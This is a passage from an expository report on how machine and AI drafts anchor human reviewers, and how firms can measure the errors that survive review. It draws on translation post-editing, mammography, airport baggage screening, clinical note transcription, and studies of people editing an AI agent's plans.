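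Vocabulary was less varied when students edited DeepL drafts. The post-edits contained 742 different words out of 9,603, against 1,045 out of 9,838 in the unaided translations. That probably overstates the effect on any one text, because the counts seem to pool several students' translations, and translations that start from the same draft will resemble one another. When variety was measured over successive short stretches of text, the gap was smaller, at 0.37 against 0.39. The drafts' influence was clearest in sentence structure. Students who worked unaided rearranged groups of words relative to the English 1,397 times, against 1,133 times with DeepL drafts and 998 with Google's. Schumacher suggests that professionals might have shown differences where the students didn't.

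Even a large sample proves little without a comparison group, and Litwin (2025) had none. For *Translation and Anchoring Bias*, Litwin collected 94 Polish students' translations of a tourist text about Rhodes. The anchor was the wording of the English source, itself a translation from Greek, and there was no machine draft. The English text told visitors that "one can determine the ruins" of a church. In 66 of the translations, the ruins remained something a visitor sees, while the other 28 recast the sentence so that the ruins stand somewhere or catch the eye. The number of translations that kept the English sentence order was also 66, by coincidence.

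Litwin reads these figures as an anchoring effect in 70% of the translations. But following the source is part of a translator's job, and many of the students might have chosen the same framing if the English had been worded differently. If some students had been more easily anchored than others, those who kept the framing should also have tended to keep the sentence order, but they kept it less often (68%) than those who changed the framing (75%). Litwin also tested whether the anchored versions had a different average word length, and neither result was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.16).

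### Giving people different drafts

Litwin could have tested the idea by giving a random half of the students an English version in which the ruins "stand opposite the palace". Any consistent difference between the two groups' translations would have come from the wording.

The same design works for numbers. Suppose one group of planners sees a forecast of 160 and another sees 80 for the same product. Their final forecasts average 140 and 100. The anchoring index divides the difference between the finals by the difference between the drafts:

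anchoring index = (140 − 100) / (160 − 80) = 0.5.

An index of 0 means the draft made no difference on average, and an index of 1 means the final answers differed by as much as the drafts did. Nobody has to work from scratch, and if the groups are large enough, the draft is the only important difference between them.

The index doesn't show how much each draft moved its group. If the planners would have averaged 120 unaided, each draft moved its group by 20. If they would have averaged 100, the low draft had no effect and the high one moved its group by 40. Only a group that forecasts without a draft can distinguish these cases. The index also depends on which drafts the researcher picks, since people may dismiss a forecast of 1,600 but follow one of 160. And at least one group usually gets a bad draft, which is acceptable in an experiment but hard to justify with real patients or payments.

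Medical researchers therefore tend to use invented or old cases. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) showed 20 radiology residents 15 synthetic breast-imaging cases. Each case appeared with an AI estimate of the cancer risk that either agreed with the case or didn't.

A better-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, gave 27 radiologists a mix of correct and wrong suggestions for rating mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These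 gaps are larger than the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones. The researchers would have needed unaided readings of the same images to separate the two.

### Recording the person's own answer first

If the planner writes down her own forecast before she sees the computer's, the missing number is available for every decision she makes. Researchers who study advice then calculate the weight of advice:

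weight of advice = (final − own first answer) / (draft − own first answer).

If an editor first writes 100, sees a draft of 160 and settles on 145, the weight is (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 0.75, which means she moved three-quarters of the way to the draft. A weight of 0 means she kept her own answer, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the draft.

The calculation is unreliable when the two answers are close. If she writes 100, sees 102 and settles on 105, her weight is 2.5, and if her first answer matches the draft exactly, the weight is undefined. Analysts should decide how to treat such cases before they look at the data. People also change their minds on a second look even without a draft, so a careful study needs a control group that reconsiders without seeing one. Writing down an answer first makes people think about the task and perhaps feel committed to their answer, so the measured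 weight may be lower than in ordinary review, where the draft comes first. Some people propose the procedure as a remedy for anchoring partly for this reason. The procedure is hardly practical for long texts, because few doctors would write a whole report just to find out how much a draft changes it.

A weight does not show why someone changed their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They then reassessed the images with an AI's output and gave a reason for each change. When they changed a rating, the reasons were split fairly evenly between seeing a finding they had overlooked until the AI pointed to it, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only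 their confidence, the usual reason was trust in the AI. A resident who looks again and finds a real lump and one who simply defers to the AI could both have a weight of 1, although only the first has learned something from it.

In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of giving readers advice before and after they make their own decision. AuntMinnieEurope describes the experiment in *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with the recommendations and heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on. The researchers had shifted 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the readers.

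| Altered recommendation shown | AI alone | AI with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reader's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the reader's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The first row counts what Pesapane and colleagues call automation bias, readings in which the radiologist followed the wrong recommendation. The second counts what they call anchoring, readings in which the radiologist gave up a correct first answer for the wrong recommendation. Their labels depend on when the advice appeared. A radiologist who sees the advice first may examine the image thoroughly and still drift towards the suggested category, which would be anchoring in the usual sense.

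The two rates are similar but not quite comparable. The altered recommendation was only one category off, so some readers who saw it first would have chosen that category anyway, and the pull must be somewhat weaker than 36.1% suggests. The researchers could estimate how much weaker from the first round, in which the same people read the same images alone. The 33.9% in the second row may be too low. A reader whose first answer was already wrong had no correct answer to give up, so if the 180 readings include such cases, the rate for readers who started out right was higher. Either way, giving their own answer first did not protect these radiologists very well.

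The heatmaps roughly halved both rates. But the readers always saw them in the last round, so practice may explain part of the improvement. There were only six readers, half of the cases were cancers, and the AI was wrong far more often than a system in hospital use would be. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the researchers see the experiment as a demonstration of the effect, not an estimate of how often it happens in screening.

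### When a strong pull is right

A weight of 0.75 may sound like too much deference, but whether it is depends on how good the draft is. Suppose that the planner's own forecasts and the computer's are both right on average and that their errors are unrelated. If she puts weight w on the draft, her final forecast is (1 − w) × own + w × draft. Its error variance, which is the average squared error, is

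(1 − w)² × (her error variance) + w² × (the draft's error variance).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

best weight = her error variance / (her error variance + the draft's error variance).

Suppose her errors have a standard deviation of 20 units. If the draft's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so 0.75 is about right. If the draft's errors have a standard deviation of 40, the best weight is 400 / (400 + 1,600) = 0.2, so 0.75 is far too high. The table shows the standard deviation of her final error in each case.

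| What she does | Good draft (10) | Poor draft (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the draft | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Gives it a weight of 0.75 | 9.0 | 30.4 |
| Gives it the best weight | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| Accepts it unchanged | 10.0 | 40.0 |

A weight of 0.75 on the good draft cuts her error by more than half, but the same weight on the poor draft makes her error much larger than it would have been had she never seen the draft. A small weight on the poor draft would still have reduced her error a little, because its errors partly cancel hers.

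These results depend on the two assumptions. If both forecasts rely on last month's sales, they will tend to be wrong together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weights in this example become 1 for the good draft and 0 for the poor one, so combining the forecasts no longer helps. A consistent bias also carries over into the final forecast. If the computer always forecasts 30 units too high, a planner who gives it a weight of 0.75 and doesn't correct for the bias will forecast 22.5 units too high.

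An average weight can also hide whether a planner can tell good drafts from poor ones. Suppose half the drafts are good and half are poor. A planner who gives the good ones a weight of 0.8 and the poor ones 0.2 has an average weight of 0.5, the same as a planner who gives every draft 0.5. But the first planner's errors have standard deviations of 8.9 on good drafts and 17.9 on poor ones, while the second's have standard deviations of 11.2 and 22.4. To know which planner it has, a firm needs the planner's first answers, the drafts and the actual sales.

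### Drafts of graded quality

Researchers can give editors good and bad draft translations and check whether the finished texts differ in quality, even though no one can calculate the best weight to give a draft. Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) did this in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*. They took eight English documents, including news, a lease and an audit report, and obtained Czech drafts from 13 machine translation systems. Ten of these were one system at different stages of its training, so some were weaker than others. The researchers also included a human translation and the English text alone, to be translated from scratch. Fifteen professional post-editors each worked on all eight documents, with a different draft source for each document. Then 17 other professionals revised the results and rated the errors they found from 0 (neutral) to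 3 (critical).

Post-editors changed the better drafts less. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between draft and edited text was 0.65 for the weakest system, 0.80 for several of the best and 0.90 for the human translation. But the errors reviewers found in the edited texts were not significantly related to draft quality. The extra editing seems to have brought the worse drafts to about the same standard as the better ones.

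Most of the systems were close in quality, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The design also measures whether the draft's pull harms the edited text, not how strong the pull is. Two edited texts can have equally few errors while each keeps much of its own draft's vocabulary, which Toral's measures would detect and an error count would miss. This matters to a developer who wants to train on edits, because the system could learn its own habits from the edited texts.

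In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), evaluators gave DeepL's drafts of specialised texts the highest scores, but the best edited texts came from drafts by another system, Systran (an average of 89.7 against 84.5). Poor drafts may also harm some editors' work more than others'. Specialists in language technology edited the poor drafts from a third system, eTranslation, to about their usual standard, while the translators' versions scored fairly low.

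Zouhar and colleagues also tested the second round of review. Reviewers changed little in texts that had already been post-edited, with an average similarity of 0.93 before and after review. The researchers had mixed in unedited drafts from one of their best systems. When post-editors edited that system's drafts in the first round, the similarity was 0.80. When reviewers received them as if they were nearly finished, it was 0.92. Yet the reviewers rated the errors in these drafts at 0.83 per sentence, compared with 0.28 for the same system's drafts after post-editing.

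This is partly because the reviewers were told to fix only real errors and leave matters of taste alone, and over a third of the edits in Koponen and Salmi's small study were optional. But the instructions also warned that some of the texts might be unedited machine output. The reviewers may still have expected clean texts and so corrected less. If so, a second reviewer adds less protection than a firm might assume.

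## Measuring how many errors survive review

Since an edit log can't tell a missed error from a correct proposal, counting surviving errors takes independent evidence of which proposals were wrong.

A firm can plant errors in proposals, ask an expert to recheck a random sample of accepted proposals, or have two people review the same proposals separately and compare what they caught. All three methods tend to make reviewers look better than they are, though for different reasons.

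### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which almost never appear, so an airport can't judge its screeners by their real finds. Many airports instead use threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software shows whether it inserted an item. If it did, the screener checks the image again without the item; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The software records which inserted items each screener catches and misses.

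Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering about 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners. Inserted items appeared in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

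The scores therefore help tell strong screeners from weak ones, but they exaggerate how much screeners catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the inserted images. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who scores 90% on inserted images should not expect to find 90% of real threats.

### Why obvious seeds flatter the reviewer

Some of the inserted images are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% either looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag.

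The same researchers then had 83 other screeners search these images and found that weapons lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Without this visual glitch, the airport's miss rate would have risen only slightly, from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%. The contents of the bag mattered much more. Detection was about 10 percentage points lower once the researchers left out the images with simple contents, which a real smuggler would probably avoid.

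The same thing can happen with text or payments. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If one in five of the agent's real errors is obvious, she catches 51% of the real errors. If four in five of the planted errors are obvious, she catches 84% of the planted errors, and her manager concludes from that figure that few errors get through.

Planting errors also changes how people review. Reviewers are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and airports insert images of weapons partly to counteract this. A detection rate measured during seeding may therefore overstate the rate in the weeks after it stops. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only inserted weapons may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it inserted nothing.

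### Planting errors in an agent's proposals

For an agent that pays bills, a list of its own past errors is a good source of seeds. These might include swapped digits, a second payment for the same invoice or a forgotten credit note. The seeds should contain roughly the same mixture of errors as the agent's real work, including missing steps. Somebody who isn't a reviewer needs to confirm that each altered proposal is really wrong and that a careful clerk could tell from the documents available to her. Because earlier reviewers or auditors found the errors on the list, it probably lacks the errors that are hardest to detect.

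The European Commission's (2015) rules for airport systems carry over fairly well. Nothing was allowed to warn the screener that an inserted image was coming, and only authorised staff could manage the system. Where airports used stored images of complete bags, the collection had to be large enough that a screener would be unlikely to see the same one twice within 12 months. After each hit or miss, the software had to display a message with the image. Screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied knew the system was monitoring them, but not which bags it would use.

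Removing the seed matters more with an agent than with an X-ray image, because an approved payment moves real money. If the firm changes a correct payment of €1,840 to €1,480 before showing it to the clerk, the payment system should refuse the seeded version whatever she decides. Cancelling it after approval is riskier, since a crash before the cancellation could let the payment go through. The agent also has to wait, or it might email the printer that €1,480 is on its way. Once the clerk has decided, the software tells her about the seed and gives her the original payment to review.

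Each seeded error needs a hidden label in the log so that nobody later counts it as the agent's mistake or trains a model on it. For irreversible actions, such as deleting files, the firm should run the test on a copy of the system.

### How many seeds are enough

A clerk who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so she may be missing anywhere from a fifth to three-fifths of such errors. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. These intervals account only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured rate will tend to be too high for real errors, and planting more easy ones will only narrow the interval around that rate.

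Comparing individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In most of the half-year periods they studied, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took roughly 100 inserted images per screener. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching that took 214 images on average. In the last half-year, screeners caught most of the inserted images, and reaching even 0.7 took 189, because it takes many more trials to tell people apart when nearly all of them score close to 100%.

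If a clerk reviews 100 proposals a day and three of them are seeds, she needs about 33 working days to see 100 seeds. A small firm could pool several clerks' results to estimate the team's detection rate, but it would have little basis for ranking the clerks.

### Rechecking what reviewers accepted

Having an expert look for the agent's real errors avoids the problem of unrealistic seeded errors. Suppose the firm's clerks approve 900 of 1,000 payments unchanged. An accountant compares a random 200 of these with the invoices and finds six errors, or 3%. That suggests about 27 wrong payments among the 900, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 58. If the clerks noticed and edited 63 other flawed payments, their detection rate is 63 / (63 + 27) = 70%, although the sample is consistent with rates from 52% to 84%. Finding no errors in 100 payments would show only that the error rate is probably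 below 3%.

The sample has to be random because the errors that surface on their own are not typical. For example, a printer will report an underpayment faster than an overpayment. The accountant should also recheck some of the edited payments, since an edit may have failed to fix an error or introduced a new one.

Picinini and Ueffing (2017), in *A detailed investigation of Bias Errors in Post-editing of MT output*, measured how many machine translation errors survived human correction at eBay. A post-editor had corrected Portuguese machine translations of product descriptions, about 15,000 words. Another language expert reviewed the result and wrote a corrected reference version. Comparing the two versions showed that the post-editor had accepted about 18 machine errors per 1,000 words. In one case, the machine had translated "neck pain" as pain in the throat.

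The amount of editing gave little indication of where these errors were. In segments that contained an accepted error, the post-editor had made about 21 changes per 100 words, compared with 26 elsewhere. Picinini and Ueffing left out a stretch where the post-editor had skipped or rushed the work, because they wanted to study errors that someone had looked at and accepted. A firm that wants to know how many errors reach its customers would need to count such stretches too.

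Experts also miss errors, and seeing the approved version can anchor them just as the draft anchored the reviewer. It helps if an accountant checking a clerk's work works out the right amount from the invoice before looking at what the clerk approved.

### Estimating the misses from two reviewers

When no one knows the right answers, the overlap between two reviewers can give an estimate. Suppose they check the same batch of proposals separately. The first catches 30 errors and the second catches 24, with 18 in common. The second reviewer therefore caught 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all the errors in the batch, her 24 catches imply a total of 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general,

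estimated errors = (first reviewer's catches × second reviewer's catches) / catches in common.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so both missed an estimated four. A small change in the overlap changes this number a lot. With 16 catches in common, the estimated total rises to 45 errors, of which both missed seven, and with 20 it falls to 36, of which both missed two.

We can apply the formula to data from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Two people independently marked errors in 33 medical notes. Together they found 329 errors, 171 of which both found. If each found about the same number, each found about 250, and the formula gives 250 × 250 / 171, or about 365 errors in total. About 36 errors would then have escaped both people. Of the 158 errors that only one person found,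 126 were minor changes to ordinary English words.

The formula assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, so that an error missed by one is no harder than average for the other. If both of them see the same draft, this is unlikely to be true. A fluent but wrong sentence can mislead both in the same way. Suppose a batch contains 40 errors that a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing and 20 that the draft makes almost impossible to notice:

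| | Noticeable | Hidden by the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the batch | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| First reviewer catches | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Second reviewer catches | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Both catch | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Neither catches | 4 | 20 | 24 |

The reviewers' catches are the same as before, so the formula still gives 40 errors, including four that both reviewers missed. The draft actually contains 60 errors, 24 of which both reviewers missed. When reviewers share a draft, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

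The estimate can also be too high. If one clerk concentrates on amounts and the other on bank details, they will catch few of the same errors, and the formula will imply many missed errors that don't exist. This is probably less common when both follow the same instructions.

If one of the two reviewers works from the source documents without seeing the draft, the draft can't influence both of them, but that reviewer has to do the task from scratch. At the very least, the second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's decision. The apparent source of a decision can also matter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a person.

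### Which errors get through

Measured detection rates are often low, at least among students. In *Source or Target First?* (Volkart, Girletti and colleagues), 20 master's students in Geneva corrected DeepL's French or Italian translation of an English news article. Two translation professors, one for each language, had marked the errors beforehand, 52 in French and 42 in Italian. The students were supposed to produce text of publishable quality, but on average they corrected half of the marked errors.

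The researchers varied whether the students saw the English sentence or the draft first. This made no significant difference to how many errors they corrected, although those who saw the English first made slightly more optional changes. When the draft came first, students spent an average of 58 seconds on it before opening the English, and some finished editing the sentence before then. Without the English, it is almost impossible to catch a sentence that reads well but reverses the meaning of the original. The students had little practical experience of post-editing, so professionals would probably do better. Only one professor marked each language, so some of the "errors" may have been matters of taste.

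Errors can be harder to find in better drafts. In *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, Yamada (2019) repeated a 2014 experiment after Google had replaced its statistical translation system with a neural one that produced more fluent text. Students in Japan corrected the new system's draft translation of the same 486-word English passage about Steve Jobs.

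| | Statistical draft | Neural draft |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in the draft | 31 | 10 |
| Average number corrected | 24.1 (77.7%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Average number left | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural draft but left fewer than half as many in the final text. A firm that looked only at the correction rate would think review had got worse, though the finished texts alone might suggest that the students had improved. Yamada suggests that the neural system made errors more like a person's, which students found harder to recognise. The comparison covers one short text and different students in different years, so the 10-point gap in correction rates is uncertain.

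Yamada also summarises a 2017 study by Comparin and Mendes of English-to-Italian drafts, in which post-editors corrected 85% of the errors. A relatively large share of the remaining errors were in accuracy rather than fluency, plausibly because editors are less likely to check the original when a phrase reads smoothly. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises a similar concern about AI models in medicine, whose fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than their answers deserve, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

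A wrong detail in a drafted report at least gives the reader something to question. If the draft leaves out a fact, the reader has to notice that something is absent. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, planted both kinds of error. Three readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting either from a standard template for a normal scan or from a simulated AI draft. The researchers had placed one to three errors in half of the drafts. (The QE4PE translation experiment, which a later section describes, also used inserted errors.)

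The drafts cut the median time per report from 573 to 435 seconds. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in those that began with a draft and 0.38 in the others. That is about eight errors in 30 reports against 11 in 29, far too few to show whether the drafts made the reports safer or more dangerous. Acosta and colleagues give no detection rate for the planted errors. Their software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which would have drawn attention to an invented tumour but not to a missing one, where the draft would have contained only the usual wording for a normal scan.

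When an AI system failed to mark cancers, readers became much more likely to miss them in the mammography experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to detect, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. They also fixed their eyes on the images slightly less often, at 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

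The AI also raised false alarms in 14 cases. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the AI, up from 21% when working alone, so they didn't simply obey the system. They may have been reassured when the AI marked nothing, but more sceptical when it did mark something. Some of the change could come from a greater readiness to clear cases the second time, since every reader worked alone first and with the AI second. The AI was wrong in almost half of the cases, by design, and the readers had little experience of using it, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The drop may therefore differ in size in ordinary screening, but it is large enough to make missing marks a serious concern.

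Reviews of drafted medical notes support the same conclusion. In *For the record*, O’Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) examined research on systems that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Reported rates suggest that the drafts leave out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcript, and that 1.47% of the sentences in the notes contain invented material. Omissions are more common, but the researchers behind those figures classed 44% of the inventions, compared with 16.7% of the omissions, as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

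*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented treatment. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the patients whose drafts had omissions. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physicians had left out the same item as the AI, which suggests that some of the omissions hardly mattered. Five of the six physicians removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

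Human review can still remove most serious errors. O'Kane and colleagues mention a fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, which matches the results of Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that doctors dictated in 2016 and speech recognition software converted to text. A professional transcriptionist edited each note, then the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own transcription of the recording. Because language models didn't draft these notes, the results are weak evidence about notes that they do draft.

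| | Software's draft | After transcriptionist | After doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Deletions as a share of all errors | 34.7% | 37.7% | 40.5% |

The transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors cut the remainder by about half. Missing words made up a growing share of the remaining errors. In one note, a doctor had prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours as needed. The software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The shortened instruction looks complete, and a patient following it would take oxycodone around the clock.

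An agent's errors are also hard to catch when they are rare, because after hundreds of correct proposals a reviewer expects the next one to be correct too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* notes that computer aids for mammography reduce this problem when they are accurate, but that readers miss more cancers when the aids are wrong.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

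Whether review helps depends on the damage that reviewers do as well as on what they miss. Let e be the share of proposals that are flawed before review, d the detection rate, c the share of detected flaws that the reviewer repairs correctly, and h the share of sound proposals that the reviewer damages. (In the earlier edit-rate formula, h meant something else.) Reviewers repair a share dc of the flawed proposals, which leaves e(1 − dc). They also spoil (1 − e)h of the sound ones. So

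share flawed after review = e(1 − dc) + (1 − e)h.

Suppose reviewers detect 60% of flaws, repair 90% of those correctly and damage 2% of sound proposals. For 1,000 proposals:

| Flawed before review | Flaws that remain | Sound proposals damaged | Flawed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 92 | 16 | 108 |
| 100 (10%) | 46 | 18 | 64 |
| 20 (2%) | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| 5 (0.5%) | 2 | 20 | 22 |

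At 10%, review removes more than a third of the flawed proposals. At 2%, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, leave more flawed proposals than they started with. The break-even point is where repairs and damage are equal, e·dc = (1 − e)h, which gives

e = h / (h + dc) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54) ≈ 3.6%.

The small Finnish study by Koponen and Salmi provides a rough check on whether such values are realistic. Leaving aside the few partly necessary edits, 433 words needed changing, and the students corrected 377 of them, so dc was about 0.87. They damaged 36 of the 1,271 words that were fine, so h was about 2.8%. Their break-even point would have been about 3%. Since a quarter of the words in their draft needed changing, editing helped a great deal. The same students might have made a much better draft worse. (The next section describes people damaging correct plans drawn up by agents.)

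The four quantities can affect one another. If reviewers relax because the agent is nearly always right, d may fall to 0.3, and at e = 2% the number of flawed proposals after review would rise from 29 to 34. But relaxed reviewers also change less. If h also fell to 0.5%, there would be about 19 or 20 flawed proposals after review, compared with 20 before it, so the firm would be paying for reviews that barely reduce the number of flawed proposals.

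The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If a surviving flaw is ten times as bad as a harmful edit, the break-even point in the example drops from 3.6% to about 0.4%, and reviewing an agent that errs 2% of the time becomes worthwhile. The difference could easily be that large where reviewers mostly stop large payments to the wrong account and their harmful edits mostly introduce clumsy wording.

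A firm whose agent rarely errs therefore needs to measure harmful edits as carefully as missed errors. Tests with planted errors can't measure harmful edits because they include no sound proposals, so the firm also has to recheck what reviewers did to proposals it knows were correct. The sample has to be large. If reviewers damage four of 200 sound proposals, the 95% interval for h, the rate of such damage, is about 0.8% to 5%, which puts the break-even point between 1.4% and 8.5%.

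Reviewing fewer proposals may leave fewer errors. Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 payments are wrong, and 15 of those are among the 150 that go to new suppliers. Reviewing everything leaves about 29 wrong payments, and reviewing nothing leaves 20. If the clerks review only the payments to new suppliers, they miss about seven of the 15 errors there and make about three correct payments wrong. Including the five errors among the unreviewed payments, about 15 payments are wrong.

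## What happens when people edit an agent's plans and actions

People who edit an agent's plan can make a good plan worse, just as post-editors can damage a good translation. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured how often editing helped and how often it did harm. In the study, 248 online participants worked with an agent that did everyday jobs in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a currency trade or a flight booking.

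### Editing plans and steering actions

One group let the agent plan and act on its own. A second group could edit the plan, a third could steer the actions, and a fourth could do both. Participants editing a plan could rewrite, add or delete a step, or split one step in two. Those steering saw each action before it ran and could approve it, tell the agent in words what to change, or pick a different action and fill in the details themselves.

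Everyone worked on the same six tasks. The agent's plan was flawed in three and perfect in the other three. The researchers rated the edited plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether each task ended correctly.

| Task | Plan as drafted | Plan after editing | Correct: agent alone | Correct: steering only | Correct: editing only | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
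| Pay a card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could steer changed at least one action. Yet overall success ranged only from 47% to 56% across the groups, and the differences were not statistically significant.

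Editing clearly helped with only one plan, the one for the currency task. The task called for two trades, but the plan put both in a single step. The agent took only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it made only one trade. Splitting the step would have fixed this. The average rating of 2.3 is about what you would expect if one editor in ten repaired the plan completely and the others left it alone. That fits the results, 10% to 13% of which were correct. People who could only steer had no way to add the missing trade, and none of them succeeded.

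The ratings of the three perfect plans fell, partly because they started at 5 and could only go down. But some of the damage was real. In the alarm task, without steering, the agent got the correct result 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% of the time with a plan that participants had edited. Deleting a step was the most common structural change, with 394 deletions against 183 additions and 126 splits. Some participants found the plans too detailed, so they may have deleted details that the agent needed. Most of the deletions in Koponen and Salmi's translations were unnecessary too.

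Steering helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was perfect, but while carrying it out, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Steering raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so more than three-quarters of the people who could have corrected the choice still got a wrong result.

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well calibrated if someone trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half of the answers in each of the four groups met this standard, so editing made no difference. In the groups that couldn't edit plans, only 3% to 21% of people distrusted flawed plans.

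This measure understates how well calibrated participants' trust was in some cases and overstates it in others. The card-payment plan was flawed, but the agent working alone still paid correctly 78% of the time, so people who trusted the plan were usually right about the outcome. The trip plan was perfect but nearly always failed. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing people's trust in the result with whether the result was correct. On that measure, trust was well calibrated in 64% to 66% of cases, again with no significant difference between the groups.

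The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model several generations old, so the experiment is better evidence about people than about current agents. A current agent would probably get most of these tasks right. Reviewers would then have fewer bad plans to repair and more good ones they could damage, so review could fall below its break-even point. The participants were also crowd workers with little at stake, earning a £0.05 bonus for each good plan or correct result. People booking their own flights might check more carefully.

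In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha let merchants at a car-parts retailer override an automated tool's inventory decisions. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The merchants may have known things about newer products that the sales history didn't yet show.

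### Why a wrong answer can look right

Users often see an agent's work only when it is finished, and then have to find out whether something went wrong along the way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people do this with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Magentic-UI displays a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

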